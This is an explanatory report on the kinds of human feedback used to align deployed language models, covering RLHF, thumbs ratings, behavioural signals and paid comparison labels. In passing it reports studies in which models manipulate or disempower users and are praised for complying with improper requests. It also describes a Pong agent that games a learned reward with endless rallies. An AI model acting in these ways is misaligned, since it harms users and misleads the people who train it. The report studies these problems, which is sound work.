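# What kinds of human feedback are needed to align deployed AI systems

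## What must people tell the developers of a deployed AI system?

Human feedback is whatever people do or say about an AI system's output that its developers use to change the system. It may be a click on a thumbs-up button, a paid worker's judgment that one answer is better than another, a complaint, or a doctor's correction. Developers of language models (programs that write text by predicting what comes next) rely on it heavily because nobody has managed to define in code what a good answer is. They use it to *align* a system, which means making it behave as its users intend and in ways that everyone else it affects can accept.

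A deployed AI system consists of a trained network (the model), the product around it (the company's written instructions, the memory, the search and other tools, the buttons on the screen), and the people who use it for something that matters to them. The product and its users change what developers need to find out.

### What changes when a system goes into use

Developers choose the questions in laboratory tests, but after deployment the questions come from other people. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that a test set typically holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models handle billions a day. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million queries, a test of a thousand queries has only about a 0.1% chance of producing even one (1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)¹⁰⁰⁰), but a billion queries a day would produce about a thousand.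 Even a test that perfectly resembled real use could therefore miss the failure, and tests usually don't resemble it perfectly. A trial release to a few users helps, but it captures only the requests made at that time, and the way people use a model changes.

People's requests also differ from what academic test-makers expect. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that only about 18% of the requests customers sent to early versions of OpenAI's instruction-following models were for classification or question answering, the usual tasks in public test sets, while about 57% were for open-ended writing or brainstorming.

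*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,298 people in the UK responded to medical scenarios drafted by doctors. Each participant had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group, and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

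The transcripts show that information was lost in both directions between users and models. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73% of the conversations, well below their performance without users. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Users also often failed to carry a correct suggestion into their final answer. The models' advice could also be inconsistent. Two people sent very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care. Exam-style tests did not predict these failures. In several cases a model scored above 80% on matching medical exam questions while people using it scored below 20%. Simulated patients were a poor guide too. The participants were only imagining their symptoms,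 and all three models date from 2024, so newer ones may well ask better questions. Still, the models had enough medical knowledge for the task, and more of it would not have fixed the conversations.

### Why tests of the model cannot settle the matter

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, make a general argument of this kind. They separate four levels at which one can collect evidence: the model (what training has built into it), the response (its answers to fixed inputs), the interaction (how it conducts a conversation) and the deployment (the whole system inside some workflow, with its policies and oversight). Behaviour in use, they write, is

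B = f(M, S, C)

where M is the model's weights, S the scaffolding around it (prompt, memory, retrieval of documents, interface, tools) and C the context, meaning the users, the task and whoever is in charge of supervision.

Their example is two systems for clinicians that run on the same model. System A passes each question straight to the model and returns the first reply. System B makes the model ask for the patient's history, current medicines and allergies before it recommends anything. When a clinician asks about a drug interaction, system A answers only the surface question, while system B waits until it has the missing details. Testing M alone gives both systems the same score, so the score doesn't show which is safer. The model's score carries over only if S and C are fixed or make no difference.

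This logic is hard to fault, but it shows only that model tests are insufficient. They are still useful, because a model that has never learned of a drug interaction is likely to miss it under either arrangement. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, but they also make the bolder claim that the field's existing tests are mostly at the wrong level. Two outside coders scored 16 well-known benchmarks on eight features of interaction. None measured whether a system helps its user check an answer, and only one earned even partial credit for measuring the user's control over how the system reaches an answer. The eight features come largely from research on human–computer interaction, and Vishwarupe and colleagues concede that a list drawn from another tradition would have produced a different audit.

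They also ran a small experiment, with 180 transcripts from three models under four sets of system instructions. One set required the model to state its uncertainties and assumptions and to offer ways of checking the answer. On a scale from 0 to 2 for that kind of help, these instructions raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 from 0.42 to 2.00. OpenAI's older GPT-4o scored 0.33 under every set of instructions. The results are tentative, since the experiment had only a dozen underspecified requests per condition and no real users, but they suggest that a developer who switches models can't assume the old safeguards will still work.

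Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the usage data companies may already collect, such as clicks, retention and completed tasks, track the deployer's goals, which may not be the user's. Four years earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had made a similar point: an OpenAI customer might want a model that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. Developers therefore also need users' own judgements of what the system did for them.

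### How judgements become training

The standard way of turning such judgements into behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. In reinforcement learning, a program tries things and an algorithm makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that the reward could come from people. Raters watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip. A second program learned to predict their picks and supplied the reward. About 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, were enough to train a simulated robot to do backflips, a behaviour that is hard to score with a hand-written rule. Ouyang and colleagues then applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, using a broad range of customers' requests, and called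 the result InstructGPT. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023), a review of 95 papers, describes much the same general procedure.

For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, and the work went in four steps.

1. **Example answers.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
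2. **Comparison labels.** For about 33,000 prompts, a contractor received between four and nine answers from the model and ranked them from best to worst. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs; a ranking of nine yields 36.
3. **Reward model.** A separate network learned from those pairs to give any answer a single score, higher for the answers that contractors tended to prefer.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** The main model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the main model towards higher scores, with a penalty for straying too far from the model of step 1. No human judged anything at this stage.

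The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters.

The bridge between steps 2 and 3 is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score r_A and answer B has score r_B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Christiano and colleagues compare reward scores to Elo ratings in chess. The difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one will beat the other, and the difference between two answers' reward scores gives the probability that a person will choose one over the other. If 73 people in 100 prefer answer A to answer B, then r_A − r_B = ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99, so A should score about one point higher than B. An even split gives a difference of zero, and a 95 to 5 split gives about 2.9. The predictions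 depend only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change them.

In practice, developers rarely have many people's opinions on the same pair. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons were judged by one contractor each, to limit cost. The reward model therefore has to generalise from single verdicts on many different pairs, and training adjusts its scores to make those verdicts, taken together, as probable as possible. The score predicts what a rater would pick, so it omits anything that choice doesn't reflect.

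Collecting comparisons only at the start is not enough. When Christiano and colleagues tried it, an agent playing the tennis-like game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without scoring any, which produced endless rallies. The learned reward had captured only part of the goal, and as training changed the agent's behaviour, the agent met situations that no rater had judged. Developers can therefore repeat steps 2 to 4 with new comparisons. Releasing a system to the public exposes it to new situations faster than any training run does.

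The methods for training on human feedback have changed since 2022. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, describes a large family of methods that skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on preferred and rejected answers. Direct Preference Optimization is the best known. Developers can also use judgements by other models and automatic checks, such as whether code passes its tests. The human feedback itself has changed less, and most large-scale training still relies mainly on the choice between two answers. Even elaborate labelling screens tend to produce this kind of choice. *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (Shi, 2026) compares six, and all three that serve language models convert whatever the rater does into a preference for one answer over another.

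### Four jobs, and a case from a pharmacy

Developers need more from people than their preferences to keep a deployed AI system working well. Feedback can serve four purposes: to *detect* that something went wrong, to *diagnose* what it was, to *correct* it by saying what should have happened, and to *set the standard* for what counts as wrong. This report uses these categories to compare kinds of feedback, but they are not an established scheme.

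The fourth job, deciding which goals take priority when they conflict, is the easiest to overlook because somebody has usually done it before the raters start. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A compliant answer to a harmful request could win under one instruction and lose under the other. More rankings would not show which instruction was right, so the researchers had to choose.

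Suppose a chain of pharmacies puts an assistant on its website. A customer with a sore knee asks whether she can take ibuprofen. She also takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and the two together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The assistant replies warmly and clearly that she can take it with food, at a certain dose, for a few days at most, but it doesn't mention the interaction.

Detection here means that somebody at the company learns the answer was bad. Diagnosis is harder, since several faults would produce the same words on the screen:

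- The model may have learned nothing reliable about the two drugs.
- The assistant should fetch the customer's prescriptions, and that lookup may have failed.
- The company's instruction to keep replies short may have squeezed out the warning.
- The customer may not have thought to mention her other medicine, and the assistant never asked.

Repairs to a deployed system range from retraining the model to rewriting one line of its instructions. Correcting an answer means supplying the one the user should have received. Somebody also has to decide whether a website should recommend medicines to people when it has no access to their prescriptions, which is not a question of pharmacology.

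Suppose that the lookup had failed. The table sets out what six kinds of feedback might then record.

| Feedback | What it would record | Jobs it does here |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up from the customer | She liked the answer | None; the failure counts as a success |
| Comparison label | A rater preferred this answer to a curter one with the same omission | None; the omission does not affect the choice |
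| Error log | The prescription lookup failed at 14:02 | Detects a technical fault and helps to diagnose it |
| Critique from the customer, after a friend warns her | "It never asked what else I take" | Detects, partly diagnoses, suggests a correction |
| Pharmacist's review | Ibuprofen with warfarin risks bleeding; advise against it and refer her to a pharmacist | Detects, diagnoses the medical error, corrects |
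| Public panel | A rule: no recommendation until the assistant has checked for other medicines | Sets the standard |

These entries depend on the details of the case. If the rival answer had mentioned bleeding, the rater might well have chosen it, and the label would have pushed the model in the right direction without giving a reason. But both answers were bad, and Kirk and colleagues found that most labelling schemes provide no way to reject both. The rater also would not have known about the warfarin. Ouyang and colleagues say their own contractors could not see the setting in which an answer would appear.

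The pharmacist can see the medical error but doesn't know that a lookup failed. An engineer who reads the log can see the failed lookup, perhaps among thousands of others, but can't tell from the log that this one put a customer at risk. The panel may never hear about the customer. Her thumbs-up was sincere, since the answer was kind and easy to follow, and she could judge those qualities.

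## What do users' ratings and behaviour reveal?

The pharmacy's customer was unusual in pressing the button, since most people rate very few answers. What a company learns from ratings depends on who gives them and what they managed to notice. Companies can also learn from people who don't rate answers. A user who asks the same question again in different words, deletes half of a suggested paragraph or types "no, that's wrong" has reacted to the answer, whether or not she meant to help improve the system. Microsoft's design guidance for AI products distinguishes explicit feedback, which users give on purpose to improve the system, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from what they do.

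### Few people rate, and they are an odd sample

Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found that Google's engineers rarely rated replies from Cider Chat, a coding assistant built into their programming software. They randomly sampled 372 people who had each sent it more than ten requests. Over nine weeks in the spring of 2025, these people sent about 36,000 messages in about 6,300 conversations. Every reply had thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, but the engineers rated about 200 replies (0.6%), spread over about 120 conversations (2%). Nam and colleagues attribute this to motivation, since rating an answer means interrupting one's work.

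A survey of ChatGPT users had very different results. For *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) questioned 526 users in May 2023. They found that 76% had used the thumbs, and about half of those said they did so at least every other time they used ChatGPT. The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Cooper and Zafiroglu were looking for people who had already given feedback, and they found many of their respondents on forums for ChatGPT enthusiasts or through a screening question about feedback. Respondents also answered from memory, and someone who rates one reply in a session of ten can truthfully say that she gave feedback that time. The survey is therefore a poor guide to how many people rate replies, but it gives some information about who they are.

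More than three quarters of the respondents were under 35, 63% were men, and 41% had seriously used AI or data science tools before ChatGPT was released. Within the sample, daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and people with earlier experience of AI tools were more likely to write a comment, though both associations were weak. Of the 78 who explained why they had never used the feedback features, about a third said they hadn't known about them, which was the most common reason.

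Users' opinions, as well as their backgrounds, affect who gives feedback. Microsoft warns that people with moderate views may not give any. Suppose 900 of an assistant's users are mildly pleased with it and 100 are annoyed, and that 1% of the pleased users and 10% of the annoyed ones rate it. The company receives nine thumbs-up and ten thumbs-down, an approval rate of 47% for a product that 90% of its users like. If annoyed users tend to quit instead of complaining, the approval rate is too high. The company can't tell from the ratings alone which has happened.

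### What people take the button to mean

*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between academic researchers and eBay, examines how companies ask for ratings. The researchers inspected 40 products and found that eight had no way to give feedback on their AI features. They catalogued the feedback tools in the other 32, asked 24 eBay staff, including designers, engineers and lawyers, to assess the usability of a dozen products, and then watched 13 eBay users try a prototype.

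Each of the 13 participants imagined a fault, such as an inaccurate or offensive answer, and showed how they would report it. When the answer was merely unhelpful, they readily used the thumbs buttons. When the problem seemed serious or technical, some skipped the thumbs and looked for a report option or a customer support link, especially if they saw the thumbs as a simple vote. Others wanted to report the problem to the chatbot itself. When a feature produced both text and a list of products, people disagreed about which one the thumbs below referred to. They also doubted that they could recognise a privacy or copyright breach well enough to tick the box for it.

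Frik and colleagues asked thirteen people to imagine faults on one company's site, so their study can't show how often users skip the thumbs-down because it doesn't seem serious enough. If this is common, thumbs-down counts are least complete for the faults that matter most. The researchers recommend keeping the thumbs, which people find quick and familiar, and adding a separate "Report a problem" option for users who find a thumb too trivial.

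Cooper and Zafiroglu criticise ChatGPT's feedback buttons more broadly. The interface encouraged quick, private judgements of the system's performance and discouraged discussion among users. Nobody could revise a rating after learning that the answer had been wrong. People also had to use ChatGPT before they could comment on it, which excludes non-users it affects, such as a tenant whose landlord uses a chatbot to write to her.

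When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it asked users to report harmful output. Yet among the 152 survey respondents who had written comments, raising a social or ethical concern was the least common main reason for writing one. Cooper and Zafiroglu blame the design of the feedback buttons. They may be right, but their survey did not compare different interfaces, and respondents may have encountered more bugs than social or ethical problems.

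A rating records only whether the user was pleased, even when she gives it freely and clearly. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, that could disempower the user, for instance by distorting her beliefs or steering her into acting against her values. Users tended to rate these conversations favourably, which is a hazard for any company that trains on ratings. The ratings applied to whole conversations, so it is not clear which replies users liked, or whether they would have liked a more careful reply just as much.

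### What people show without being asked

The simplest behavioural signal comes from autocomplete. When a tool suggests the rest of a line of code, the company can count how often programmers accept the suggestion. Their later edits are more informative. If the suggestion survives into the finished program, it was probably of some use, and if the programmer rewrites it, the new lines show what she wanted instead. Nam and colleagues point out that the acceptance rate doesn't carry over well to chat, because someone may learn from an explanation without pasting anything. Companies also track how many users come back, but that figure arrives late and doesn't show why they return or leave.

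Nam and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, score the sentiment of each user message on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive, and used the score to rate the reply just before it. Programmers often paste in error messages, which the model misclassified as anger, so a second step extracted the words a person had written and scored only those.

The method could score about 83% of messages and 67% of conversations, because a first message has no reply to react to and a third of the conversations contained only one message. But it rated about 75% of all messages neutral, 7% negative and 1% positive, so it found a reaction in only about 8%. This is still some 13 times the share of replies that received a thumb rating.

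To check the scores, two of the researchers labelled 50 messages from each class by hand. Their labels matched the scores for 85% of the negative messages, 75% of the neutral ones and 69% of the positive ones. If the neutral sample was typical, a quarter of the messages scored as neutral did contain a reaction. That would be about 19% of all messages, more than twice as many as the method caught. Only 32 of the 200 or so replies with a thumb rating also drew a message with a detectable mood, although the two signals tended to agree in those cases. People whose early messages were more negative were slightly less likely to come back in later weeks, but the correlation was only 0.15.

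Users' replies can reveal more than their mood. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two public collections of conversations. WildChat contains conversations from people who received free access to ChatGPT in return for letting researchers publish their chats, and the other collection came from a website where people compare chatbots. The team hand-labelled 109 conversations, marking every message in which a user rephrased a request, pointed out a mistake, asked for something missing or praised the answer. More than half of the users' later messages contained such feedback, nearly all of it negative.

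Other researchers have found far less feedback. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier dataset, WildFeedback, whose makers found feedback in fewer than 4% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Liu and colleagues looked only at conversations that went beyond one message, and they counted requests as mild as asking for a label on the y-axis of a chart. The amount of feedback found depends heavily on such choices, and also on the tool that does the counting. With the researchers' best instructions, the small language model GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback they had marked by hand in whole conversations. A stronger model would presumably miss less.

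Praise was a doubtful sign of quality. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than requests picked at random. Liu and colleagues read the examples and found users praising the model for complying with improper requests.

Each of these signals has an innocent explanation as well as a worrying one:

| Signal | What it can do | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
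| Thumbs-down | Detects a problem the user noticed; with a comment, helps to diagnose it | She may mean one sentence, the whole answer or the product |
| Suggestion kept, rewritten or deleted | Detects; a rewritten version can also correct | She may have kept it without reading it, or changed it as a matter of taste |
| Rephrased request | Detects; comparing the two wordings may help to diagnose | She may have noticed that her own question was unclear |
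| Irritated reply | Detects | She may be angry at a bug that the assistant didn't cause |
| Leaving | Detects weakly, when many people do it | She may have got what she came for |

None of these signals defines a good answer. A company that uses the majority's thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings as its definition has decided that good means pleasing, and the ratings can't show whether that was wise. They also can't show whether one person's complaint should change the answers other people get. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a language model judge whether complaints from real conversations should apply to everyone who asks the same question. It judged that about 48% should, and a person who reviewed 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86% of them. Many of the other complaints resembled that of a user who asks for a pasta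 recipe and then says it should be vegan, which is a good reason to change the recipe only for that user.

### Why companies should collect these signals anyway

User signals are cheap to collect. OpenAI had to hire contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, while the engineers at Google wrote their 36,000 messages to get their own work done. The signals are also more current. A paid rater's judgments from last spring apply to the system as it was then, but users can start complaining the day a prescription lookup breaks. Users also know what they were trying to do, whereas no rater could have known that the cook was vegan.

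Even a skewed sample of ratings can reveal a change. If annoyed users are always ten times as likely to rate as contented ones, the approval rate will be too low every week, but a sudden fall still suggests that something changed. This works only while the skew stays the same, so a company that moves the rating buttons or rewrites their labels can no longer compare new ratings with old ones.

Nam and colleagues propose using mood as a filter, not as a measure of quality. An 8% yield from 36,000 messages gives company staff nearly 3,000 places to look for a cause by reading the conversation. In the same logs, conversations with a negative mood ran to about ten messages, compared with about four for neutral ones, so an unusually long conversation may also indicate that a user is having difficulty without saying so.

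### Errors that users do not notice

Suppose that a system gives 100,000 answers in a week, that 500 of them contain a serious error, and that users notice 100 of the 500. Let 0.6% of answers receive a rating, the rate at Google. That figure comes from one product and one group of professionals, so it serves here only as an illustration. If people rate the errors they notice no more often than anything else, the expected number of ratings on those errors is

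100 × 0.006 = 0.6

and there is a 55% chance that the company receives none at all (0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55). People who catch a serious error probably rate more often than that. If they do so ten times as often, the company can expect six ratings.

Those six complaints will be hard to find. The 99,500 sound answers get about 600 ratings, and if 5% of these are thumbs-down because someone disliked the tone or length, the company has another 30 complaints to read. The 400 answers with unnoticed errors get two or three ratings, probably from people who were satisfied.

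More traffic solves part of this problem. With a hundred times as many answers, the company can expect 600 ratings on the errors users notice, which is plenty to study. But there would also be 40,000 errors that users don't notice, and they still won't complain about those.

The example assumes that users miss four errors in five. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure something close to this in 100,000 English conversations from WildChat. They used AI models to label whether something had gone wrong in each conversation and whether the user had given any overt sign of it. The models labelled 63% of the conversations as containing a failure. The user gave no overt sign in 79% of the failures and gave one in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed. In one common type of failure, the assistant gave a wrong answer with complete confidence and the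 user accepted it. In another, the assistant answered a slightly different question from the one the user had asked, and neither pointed this out.

An invisible failure here is one that the user didn't mention, though she may well have noticed it and left. Most WildChat conversations contain only one message from the user, so she has no chance to object in the chat, and among the longer conversations the invisible share fell to 50%. The labels also come from AI models. Potts and Sudhof report that their two main annotators, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, agreed on 94% of cases, but this shows only that the models were consistent with each other. The 63% rate is strikingly high, and both models could share a mistaken idea of failure.

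The conversations date from 2023 and 2024, so Potts and Sudhof also tested four newer models on 2,000 of the original one-message requests. The failure rate fell from about 42% to under 10%, and the great majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. The drop is informative, but the study's design made it almost certain that most failures would be invisible, because no real user saw the new answers or could reply to them.

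Visible failures were most over-represented in software development, where programmers can run the code to see whether it works. Google's engineers are therefore among the users best placed to spot a bad answer, and the same rating buttons would probably catch fewer bad answers on a website that gives advice on medicines or tax. Nam and colleagues concede that their method captures only what users perceive. A user may be annoyed by a correct answer that she doesn't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong.

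### Can a better interface get better feedback?

Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people about what they do when a conversation with an AI assistant goes wrong. Few wrote a careful correction. They repeated the request ("out of sheer laziness", one admitted), started again, tried a rival product, or fixed the flawed answer themselves. Several of the five with little experience using assistants for complex work didn't know they could give feedback.

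The researchers analysed the interviews with the help of the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which speakers cooperate by being relevant, truthful, clear and suitably informative. They identified four barriers, and in each of them a failing of the assistant meets a failing of the user:

- **Common ground.** The assistant loses track of the goal, and the user gives up reminding it.
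- **Verifiability.** The assistant makes claims that are hard to check, and the user skips the checking. One participant called his or her own method a "gut check".
- **Communication.** The assistant doesn't ask what an unclear request means, and the user can't put the problem into words.
- **Informativeness.** The assistant supplies too much or too little, and the user replies with something like "try again".

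Sharma and colleagues then built FeedbackGPT, a chat program that added tools to an unmodified OpenAI model. Users could comment on specific passages, compare two versions of an answer side by side, and ask the model to explain how it had interpreted their feedback. They could also open a panel where the model asked them questions to turn a vague complaint into a usable instruction. Twenty people each completed two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with FeedbackGPT, and spent at least 20 minutes on each.

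With the tools, the share of feedback messages that referred to the goal of the task rose from 32% to 58%, and the share that said what to change rose from 66% to 91%. Messages were also more than twice as long. The share that were clear rose from 78% to 85%, but that could easily be chance. Participants did not rate the finished text or their own productivity significantly higher, and nine of the 20 felt they still carried the burden of giving the right feedback.

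The participants came from technology companies and universities, and were probably more patient with such tools than most people would be. The tasks also suited the tools, because participants wrote about their own experience, for example in a fellowship application, and could see at once when a draft misdescribed it. A customer who asks whether she can take ibuprofen can't spot a wrong answer so easily. Even on the participants' writing tasks, about half of the model's turns in each program contained something the user couldn't readily verify.

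## What do paid comparison labels capture, and what do they miss?

A company can pay raters for comparison labels on answers its users never rate. It chooses the raters, the requests they see and what they should look for, none of which it controls when users click thumbs up or thumbs down.

### How a label is made

Developers can recruit raters themselves or buy labels from firms that manage a workforce. *Preference Data*, Lambert's chapter in an online book on RLHF, describes a purchase from the buyer's side. The buyer and the firm agree on a long instruction document that covers priorities and awkward cases. Labels then arrive in weekly batches over about six weeks. A smaller contract costs around $500,000. Buyers expect to discard more of the early batches, while the raters and instructions are still changing. The answers being compared should come from the current model or a closely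 related one, because each model tends to respond in its own way.

Raters usually see the request with two answers side by side. Many interfaces offer a five-point scale, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which ruled out ties. Lambert notes that Anthropic and others still reduced these grades to a winner and a loser before training the reward model.

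In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025), raters who had completed a two-hour training session and 100 practice items took an average of 45.2 seconds to make a plain choice between two answers, or about 80 pairs an hour. The figure is rough because the experiment had only five raters per method and was meant to promote a rival method, but 45 seconds leaves little time to check the facts in two answers.

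Developers also have to decide how to tell good labels from bad ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists some options: comparing raters with one another, comparing them with answers the developers wrote themselves, and removing raters whose choices are often unexpected. Removing those raters will raise the agreement rate even if their choices were right.

### How far raters agree

Raters agree more about errors they can see in the answer itself than about errors they have to look up. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in answers from language models. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.94 on whether the model had refused a reasonable request and 0.64 on whether the answer contained a factual error.

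People also disagree with their own earlier judgments. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged 75 pairs of answers and judged them again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of cases. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6%, not far above chance, when they had called it "slightly better". The researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models. A developer who records only which answer won treats strong and slight preferences alike.

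Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that some of the answers raters give don't express a preference at all. They used ratings from 1,500 people that Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, and looked for pairs of nearly identical exchanges rated by the same person. In 136 of 683 such pairs, the two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant gave the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues compare this to the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many survey respondents without an opinion will supply one anyway. They accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better. Their figures also come from ratings, and choices between two answers may be more consistent.

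*Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* (Yeh, Wang et al., 2025) examines why annotators disagreed about items in HH-RLHF, a popular set of comparisons that Anthropic published. It attributes 28% of the disagreement to the subjectivity of the question, 29% to different criteria (some people want a direct answer, others want a follow-up question) and 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion. That leaves only a small share for plain mistakes, and even those can be hard to establish. In one conversation about dating, a user praised board games and asked whether there were "any others you'd recommend". The original rater chose a reply about board games over one that suggested dancing and hiking. Yeh and colleagues count this as a clear error, but the user may well have wanted more board games.

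Developers often settle disagreements between raters by taking the majority's choice, averaging the scores or discarding the contested items, without asking why the raters disagreed. A majority vote is sensible when one rater has misread the question. But when raters differ over how blunt an answer may be, the vote sets the standard without anyone having decided that it should. When only one person judges each pair, as with most of the InstructGPT data, developers cannot see whether raters would have disagreed.

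Discarding inconsistent raters can also change the results. In a second dataset, where people scored how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The consistent raters may have been more careful, but a person who scores nearly everything at 100 will also look consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether the filtered data would train a better model.

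### What labels do well

Paid labelling allows checks that would be impossible with users. Hosking and colleagues slipped in answers that belonged to a different question, and raters scored these below the genuine answer more than 97% of the time, so nearly all the raters were paying attention. They also gave 200 pairs to several raters to measure agreement. A developer can repeat the exercise on the next model with the same instructions, so a change in the results is more likely to come from the model.

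A developer can also choose which cases raters judge. Users send few questions about a rare kind of emergency, and the company hears about a bad answer only after somebody has received it, but raters can judge a thousand answers to such questions before release.

Choosing between two outputs is also easier than writing one. Most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either, and Lambert considers this one of the main reasons the method works. Choosing seems easier than scoring, too. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compared the two methods for judgements of visual or artistic quality. When people scored items one at a time, their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and some used the extreme scores for 10% of items and others for 81%. Choosing between two items avoids this problem because a harsh marker and a generous one can still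 pick the same winner. Individual rankings matched the group's more closely when people made choices (correlations of 0.78 to 0.92) than when they gave scores (0.71 to 0.87).

The gain is modest, and the finding for pictures may not hold for chatbot answers. Hosking and colleagues showed raters two answers together but had them score each one separately, because earlier research had found that this produced the best agreement. Part of the advantage of comparison labels may therefore come from seeing two answers at once.

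### Confidence, length and bullet points

In 45 seconds, the easiest thing for raters to judge is how an answer looks. In a 2023 experiment by Hosking and colleagues, one group of crowdworkers scored answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked the errors. Refusals lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misreporting the information in the request lowered it much less.

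The researchers then gave the models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or hesitantly, and checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer sounded assertive. Assertiveness also correlated with the overall score (0.68), though good answers may simply tend to be more assertive. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but nothing suggests that hurried readers have become better at finding them.

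Hosking and colleagues tested qualities they already suspected. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for influences without naming them in advance. They took seven public datasets and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair they subtracted one list from the other and trained a small network, a sparse autoencoder, to describe the difference using 32 features, of which about four apply to any one pair. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the choice:

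P(A chosen) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is how much more of the feature answer A has than answer B, ℓ is the difference in their lengths, and σ turns any number into a probability. The size of β shows how strongly the feature predicts the choice between answers of equal length. The formula includes ℓ because earlier research had found that raters tend to favour longer answers. Kirk and colleagues found the same preference in PRISM, even though they had told the models to keep their answers to 50 words.

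| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Paragraphs instead of bullet points | −48 points |

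LMArena's labels come from visitors to a public website that compares chatbots, not from paid raters. This may explain why LMArena voters mark down refusals, while Anthropic's raters marked down compliance with dangerous requests. Developers often mix such datasets and so train on contradictory preferences. Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels in which voters had preferred an unsafe answer to a refusal. This raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%) without measurably reducing its other abilities. The researchers had to apply their own standard of safety, because the votes could not justify the reversal.

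These are correlations, and the features recover only about two-thirds of what an ordinary reward model learns from the same data. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with a single correct answer, such as maths problems, so their results can't show how much accuracy affects raters' choices. Preferring bullet points is reasonable, since a list is often easier to read. But they estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters preferred paragraphs, and a reward model trained on everyone's choices would learn to favour lists for those people too.

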